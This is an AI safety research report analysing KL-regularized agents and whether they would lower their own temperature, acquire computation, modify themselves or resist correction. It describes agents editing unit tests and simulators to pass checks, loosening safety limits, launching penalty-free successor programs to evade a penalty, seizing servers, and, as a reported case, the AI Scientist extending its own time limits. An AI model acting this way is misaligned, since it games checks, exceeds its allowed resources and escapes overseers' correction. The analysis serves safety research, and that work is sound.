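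−κ · log( average of exp(−v/κ) over its beliefs )

and applies the softmax rule to these adjusted values. An optimistic planner shifts its beliefs toward better possibilities in the same way.

For example, suppose the planner thinks an action has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of a reward of −1, for an average of 0.8. With κ = 1, the pessimistic planner values the action at 0.51. If new observations raise the probability of the good outcome to 99.9%, the average is 0.998 and the pessimistic value is 0.994. The discount almost disappears, even though κ has not changed, because the planner now thinks the bad outcome is very unlikely.

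Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the planner in a grid world with broad and narrow corridors leading to a goal. The penalty for falling into a hole next to the path was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Some of the lower routes crossed tiles that pushed the agent in unknown directions.

| | Pessimistic about unknown tiles | Optimistic about unknown tiles |
|---|---|---|
| High λ (0.33) | Upper broad corridor | Lower broad corridor |
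| Low λ (0.09) | Upper narrow corridor | Lower narrow corridor |

The agent's λ determined the width of the corridor it took, since an agent that often takes random steps should keep away from holes. Its attitude to uncertainty determined which side it took. When the agents could learn from 300 steps of experience, an agent with a fixed λ kept making random moves and so stayed below the best performance. The effect of an agent's attitude to uncertainty disappears once the agent has enough data to know the tiles.

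The two rationales predict this division, with one setting for resources and another for what the agent doesn't know. But in the grid world, the agent was uncertain about movements, and it could see where each tile pushed it. An agent that takes C in the running example sees only the score of 3 that it expected. More experience with the proxy would make it more confident in the proxy, so the second setting would have less and less effect while the error went undetected. To reduce its uncertainty about what people want, the agent needs evidence from people.

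### Training without a KL penalty

Some recipes for training reasoning models, which are language models that write out many steps before answering, omit the KL penalty. Both rationales can explain this. On the information-cost rationale, λ is near zero because the developer can draw a huge number of training samples. On the distrust rationale, the penalty is unnecessary because a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the proxy is almost never wrong.

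A developer who leaves out the penalty doesn't necessarily trust the proxy, either. The regret method of Wang and colleagues, for example, has no explicit penalty but allows for errors in the reward. Limits on each update and a finite number of training steps also keep a model from becoming a pure maximizer.

The two rationales lead to different recommendations when the checker has flaws. Marklund and colleagues point to recent reports of agents that modify unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. They describe how the same behavior could do harm at a power company, where an agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes a simulation. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and changes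 the simulator so that the code still passes. The distrust rationale recommends a stronger penalty or a better checker, while the information-cost rationale recommends no change because the agent has found a high score with little information processing.

A developer could tell the rationales apart by training the same model twice with the same amount of computation, once with tests it can edit and once with tests it can't. If the λ that gives the best true performance is about the same in both runs, computation determines it. If that λ is higher in the run with editable tests, distrust of the proxy determines it.

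Even a sensible KL penalty might not stop a model from editing failing tests, because programmers often have good reasons to edit tests. If the base model edits a failing test once in a hundred attempts, editing it every time adds only 4.6 nats, and aimless drift over a long reply can add more. A penalty strong enough to stop the editing would also suppress many harmless changes, so making the tests read-only is more effective for this exploit.

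## Would an agent limited by information costs lower its own temperature?

Making the tests read-only keeps an agent from editing the check on its work, but an agent with enough access might also be able to lower λ in effect, by speeding up its own code, renting more computers or handing its decisions to another program. The KL-regularized objective implies how much a lower λ is worth to the agent.

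### What a lower price is worth

At temperature λ, the best value the agent can reach is V(λ) = λ · log Z, where Z = Σ p0(a) · exp(U(a)/λ). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

dV/dλ = log Z − E_p[U]/λ = −KL(p‖p0)

where p is the softmax policy at that λ. When λ falls by a small amount, the agent gains that amount times the number of nats it already uses. A shopper who buys ten loaves a week saves ten cents when the price of a loaf drops by a cent, even if she buys exactly what she bought before. After a large price cut she may also buy more loaves, and the agent likewise uses more nats.

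In the running example, the agent uses 0.104 nats at λ = 1, so cutting λ by 0.01 raises its value by about 0.001 per decision. At λ = 0.25 it uses 6.55 nats, and the same cut raises its value by about 0.066. The agent's value rises from 0.17 at λ = 1 to 0.36 at λ = 0.5 and 1.28 at λ = 0.25, so it would give up as much as 0.18 per decision for the first halving and 0.93 for the second. Average true utility falls by 0.77 with the first halving and by 4.15 with the second, so the people concerned lose far more than the agent gains.

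Each further cut in λ gains more than the one before, so an agent may decline a small cut but accept a large one. Suppose the agent must give up one unit of score for each unit by which it lowers λ. Going from 1 to 0.5 would lose 0.5 and gain 0.18, so the agent would decline. Going from 1 to 0.25 would lose 0.75 and gain 1.11, so it would accept. An overseer who saw the agent decline small cuts therefore could not conclude that it would decline a large one.

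A KL budget creates a similar incentive, but it weakens as the budget grows. As β rises, KL divergence grows β times as fast as the average score, so a slightly larger budget raises the average score at a rate of 1/β, or λ, per nat. That rate is 1 unit of score per nat at a cap of 0.104 nats, 0.5 at 1.20 nats, and zero above 6.91 nats.

Economists can use this to let an inattentive chooser pick her own capacity for information. If each nat of capacity has a price of λ, she adds capacity until one more nat would raise her average payoff by exactly λ, and she then behaves like the commuter who faces a price per nat. At λ = 0.5, the commuter who thinks the bus is fast on 40% of days would pay up to 0.043 a day for the app that halves λ. The commuter who expects a fast bus on only 20% of days uses no nats, so a slightly lower price would not benefit her. She gains only when λ falls below about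 0.36 and finding out about the bus becomes worthwhile.

Lowering λ also can never raise the value of a decision above the highest available score, so the agent in the running example would give up at most 2.83 per decision to go from λ = 1 to zero. The possible gain can be very small. In the simulation by Ortega and colleagues with a million options, the average score rises more and more slowly as the search effort grows. At a β of 100, which takes about 200 draws, the agent is already within about 0.01 of the maximum. More computation could not add more than that to a single decision, though the total gain could still be large for an agent that makes millions of them.

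### What λ is to the agent

These gains assume that λ is a real price that can fall, like the price of electricity. But λ could instead be part of the agent's goal, in which case the agent would regard departures from the reference policy as bad in themselves. Or λ could be a number that developers used in training but that plays no part in the agent's reasoning.

The difference shows up when the agent judges a *successor*, meaning whatever will make later decisions in its place, either a modified version of itself or a program it launches. The table gives the value per decision that the λ = 1 agent from the running example would assign to successors with lower temperatures. In the fourth column, the agent cares only about the proxy score, and its designers imposed the softness of its choices.

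| Successor's temperature | λ is a price that has fallen | λ = 1 is part of the agent's goal | Only the score counts | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | −3.63 | 2.92 | −4.78 |
| toward 0 | 3 | −3.91 | 3 | −5 |

An agent whose goal includes λ = 1 would keep its temperature, and the other two would lower it as far as they could.

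### If λ is a price

The information-cost rationale treats λ as a property of hardware, as Ortega and Braun do when they give each physical device its own factor for converting information into work. An agent can then lower λ by moving to a better device or finding a better algorithm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI system would have reason to make such improvements. Faster algorithms improve a system's performance at everything it does afterwards, and more time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds computing power for search and better search algorithms to the list of things such a system would seek.

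Omohundro's argument assumes that the system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, that it can predict the effects of changing itself, and that the change doesn't use more resources than it saves. The goal can be anything, and his own example is a robot that plays chess. He only outlined the argument, without proving it or estimating how strong the incentive would be.

The penalty also applies to actions that acquire computation, so the running example can be used to estimate how likely the agent is to take one. Suppose that under p0 the agent takes an action that would halve λ, such as seizing an idle server, once in a million opportunities. Taking it with certainty is a departure of 13.8 nats from p0. Halving λ is worth 0.18 on each later decision, so at λ = 1 the agent has even odds of taking the action if it expects to make 76 more decisions. With 100 decisions ahead, the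 odds are about 80 to 1 in favor. The penalty therefore gives much less protection against an action that benefits every later decision than against one that benefits a single decision.

### If λ is part of the goal

An agent that endorses the penalty has a reason to keep it. Omohundro argued that systems would protect their goals from change, because a later version with a different goal would work against their present goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concluded that an agent will not alter its utility function or discount rate if it judges changes by its present utility function and changes itself only for a strict improvement.

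Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would modify itself. In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and also chooses the policy that will act at the next step. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to the maximum forever. An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time makes the change, and afterwards cares only about keeping its new setting. An agent that doesn't foresee how changes affect its later behavior is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident. But an agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its present utility function refuses, because its later self would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an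 agent starts out acting optimally, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by its original utility function.

The proof assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly, knows what each modification will do, and has a utility that depends only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications themselves. A KL penalty violates the last assumption because it depends on the agent's action probabilities. For a single decision, however, the algebra at the start of this report gives the same answer. The agent values a successor with policy p′ at λ · log Z − λ · KL(p′‖p*), where p* is its present policy, so any change of policy loses value by the agent's own standard. Moving to a temperature of 0.5, for example, loses 0.42.

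This stability is also a problem for designers. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specify the utility function wrongly and want to correct it, the agent will resist. In the running example, a designer who found that the proxy was worse than expected might want the agent to follow p0 exactly. An agent whose goal includes λ = 1 would count that as a loss of 0.07 per decision, so it would resist becoming more cautious as well as less cautious.

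### A cheap way around an endorsed penalty

The result also depends on which decisions the penalty covers. Suppose the agent will face the choice among A, B and C a hundred times, but can first launch a program that always takes the action with the highest score. Such programs are common, and the base policy launches one with probability 1/1000. Launching it for certain therefore has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base policy.

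| What the agent does (λ = 1) | Total proxy score | Total penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all 100 choices itself, by softmax | 27.7 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| Takes C every time itself | 300 | 691 | −391 |
| Launches the program, penalty on the agent's own actions only | 300 | 6.9 | 293 |
| Launches the program, penalty on the program's choices too | 300 | 698 | −398 |

If the penalty covers only the agent's own actions, the agent is practically certain to launch the program, and true utility over the hundred decisions is −500. The agent doesn't have to want a lower λ for this to happen, because it can keep its own temperature at 1 while the program acts without a penalty.

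Measuring the divergence between whole histories of the world would give the same 6.9 nats, because the base policy brings about the same history one time in a thousand. Building the program through many unusual steps would add to the penalty, but not enough to deter the agent on a long task. Forty commands that the base policy would each issue one time in ten add up to 92 nats. Each later decision is worth 2.83 more when the program makes it than when the agent does, so the total gain exceeds those 92 nats after 33 decisions.

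Omohundro expected something similar from a system designed with a revulsion to changing its own code. It might build "proxy agents" to do computations it can't do itself, or run a changeable layer of software on top of its unchanged code.

The obvious fix is to count a successor's choices as the agent's own, as the last row does. Launching the program is then worse than taking C by hand. But this requires deciding what counts as a successor. A copy of the agent clearly does, but it is less clear whether a spreadsheet that ranks suppliers by price does, or a person the agent has persuaded to do something. Either could carry out choices that the agent would have been penalized for making itself.

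### If only the score counts

Developers may use λ as a training setting that the trained agent doesn't represent. In that case, λ only affects which policy training produces. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the related point that a reward signal changes a network's behavior during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Similarly, a model trained with a KL penalty doesn't necessarily value staying near p0, and asking whether it would "lower its temperature" may not make sense if λ appears nowhere in its reasoning.

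The question becomes meaningful if training produces an agent that pursues the score and is soft only because of how it selects actions. Stuart Armstrong described a similar situation in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 LessWrong post. His satisficer values paperclips without limit but is content once the expected number of paperclips reaches a target. Armstrong argued that becoming a maximizer is often the simplest way for it to reach the target, since a maximizer with the same utility function always does at least as well on average. He made an exception for worlds where others punish maximizers.

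A reader of the post gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she declines the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected number before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. She therefore has to change herself to meet her target in expectation.

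Another reader objected that Armstrong had left the satisfaction out of Sally's utility function, and that she would gain nothing by changing if she placed no value on paperclips beyond the ninth. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a limited utility function, and the two agreed that the rest was a matter of wording. For a KL-regularized agent, though, this distinction is the difference between the third and fourth columns of the table of successors. The agent has a reason to stay soft if the penalty is part of its goal, but otherwise it sees the penalty as an obstacle. Everitt and colleagues observe the same pattern for random exploration, which an agent able to change itself may remove because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

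An agent that makes imperfect choices may also change itself for the worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that give up at most ε of expected utility compared with the best policy. The agents discount the future, so that utility one step later counts for γ times as much. A loss at step t then matters only γ^(t−1) as much today, and a modification that does its damage far in the future can pass as a nearly optimal choice. In the worst case, the loss at step t reaches

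ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that anyone could lose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 100 in total. The worst-case loss is 0.027 at step 100, about 1.5 at step 500, and the full 100 by about step 917.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with a perfect optimizer whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Its loss does not grow over time and is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 2 with the same numbers. This bound is useful for an agent with an imperfect proxy only if the proxy is nearly right everywhere. In the running example, the error on C is 8 units, as large as the whole range from −5 to 3, so the bound is larger than the most the agent could lose.

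These are worst-case results for agents that can change themselves in any way at any time, with no human able to correct them. They don't show that deterioration is likely, or that it would take the form of a lower temperature. Tětek and colleagues leave the information-theoretic model of limited agents, in which errors are random and have no fixed bound, for future work, so it is an open question whether a KL-regularized agent would deteriorate in the same way.

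### Which decision rules lead to power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result that doesn't require the agent to be a maximizer, which limits the hope that softening an agent with a penalty would also remove its reason to gather resources. They begin with the video game Pac-Man. If the character turns left, a ghost kills it, and if it turns right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make survival the best, because survival keeps more outcomes open.

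Their general condition is that the decision rule is *retargetable*, meaning that whenever some setting of its parameters makes it favor a small set of outcomes, rearranging those parameters makes it favor a larger set instead. If n different rearrangements always do this, then at least n times as many settings favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The condition covers maximizers, agents that learn by trial and error, and even an agent that picks outcomes at random. It doesn't cover a rule that does the same thing whatever its parameters.

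Whether a KL-regularized agent tends to acquire more computation depends on λ. Suppose it can stay within its assigned resources, which p0 does 90% of the time, or get more computation in one of two ways, each with a reference probability of 5%. The three outcomes have scores of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. At λ = 1, the agent is more likely to stay within its resources under all six orders. At λ = 0.5 it does so under four of them, and at λ = 0.25 under only two, the same number as for a pure maximizer. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents the tendency to acquire computation, but an agent that lowered its own λ far enough would bring it back.

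Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. They compare two learning algorithms on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The older one can't find its way out of the first room, whatever the reward, while the other explores well and can go wherever the reward directs it. Their theorem counts settings of the reward, but designers don't pick rewards at random. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking agent. The result wouldn't be a concern for an agent that wants what people want, or for one whose rule can be redirected only among immediate actions, not final outcomes.

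### Softness that comes from doubt

An agent that is cautious because it doubts its proxy benefits from learning what its options are really worth. Suppose that in the running example the agent takes the scores of A and B as exact but thinks there is a 50% chance that C is really worth −5 and not 3. C is then worth −1 on average, so the agent takes B for a utility of 1. If it could learn C's true value before choosing, it would take C when C was worth 3 and B otherwise, for an average of 2. Learning C's value is therefore worth 1 to the agent. Easier computation would not help it here, because it has only three options and already knows which looks best.

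The agent with an information cost of λ per nat has the opposite preferences. It treats the score of 3 as exact, so it would give up 0.18 to halve λ and nothing for a second opinion on C. This holds even if a cautious designer chose λ = 1 because the proxy might be wrong. The designer's doubt determined the size of the penalty, but the agent's objective contains only the penalty, so evidence about the goal has no value to the agent.

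As in fully updated deference, the value of evidence falls as the agent's doubt shrinks. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that C is harmful, it takes C, and checking first would be worth 0.6 to it. At a 0.1% chance, checking would be worth only 0.006 to it, even if C is in fact harmful. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning about people's wishes replaces the agent's current utility function with a new one, an agent that judges the future by its current function will prefer to stop learning. The agent in this example avoids that problem because its goal, the true utility of what it does, stays fixed while its beliefs about C change.

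### Agents that have extended their own limits

Some AI systems have loosened limits on their own computation. In 2024, Sakana AI reported two examples from its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited a script so that the script kept launching itself.

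Ordinary programming habits could explain this edit without the agent lowering its own λ. Programmers often raise time limits, and a model trained on their code will do the same. Suppose the base model extends a limit 20% of the time when a run times out, and that finishing the experiment adds 2 points to the score. An agent at λ = 1 then extends the limit about 65% of the time because finishing scores well, without valuing computation in general, and its λ stays at 1. An agent trying to lower its λ, one that pursues only the score, and one whose training happened to reward finished experiments might all make the same edit.

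An experiment could separate these explanations by offering the agent two kinds of change. The first lowers the cost of computation and lets the agent decide how much to use. The second lowers the agent's temperature, which makes its choices sharper, but leaves the computation used per nat unchanged. An agent for which λ reflects a real computational cost would give something up to get the first change, and would give up more on tasks where it already departs far from its default. It would refuse the second, because a temperature of 0.5 is worth −0.24 to it, compared with 0.17 for staying as it is. An agent that cares only about the score would accept the second change. An agent with λ = 1 in its goal would refuse it, and would gain nothing from the first change because its penalty doesn't depend on the cost of computation. Researchers would also have to make the same offers to the base model,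 because a habit of accepting upgrades could come from the human text the model learned from.
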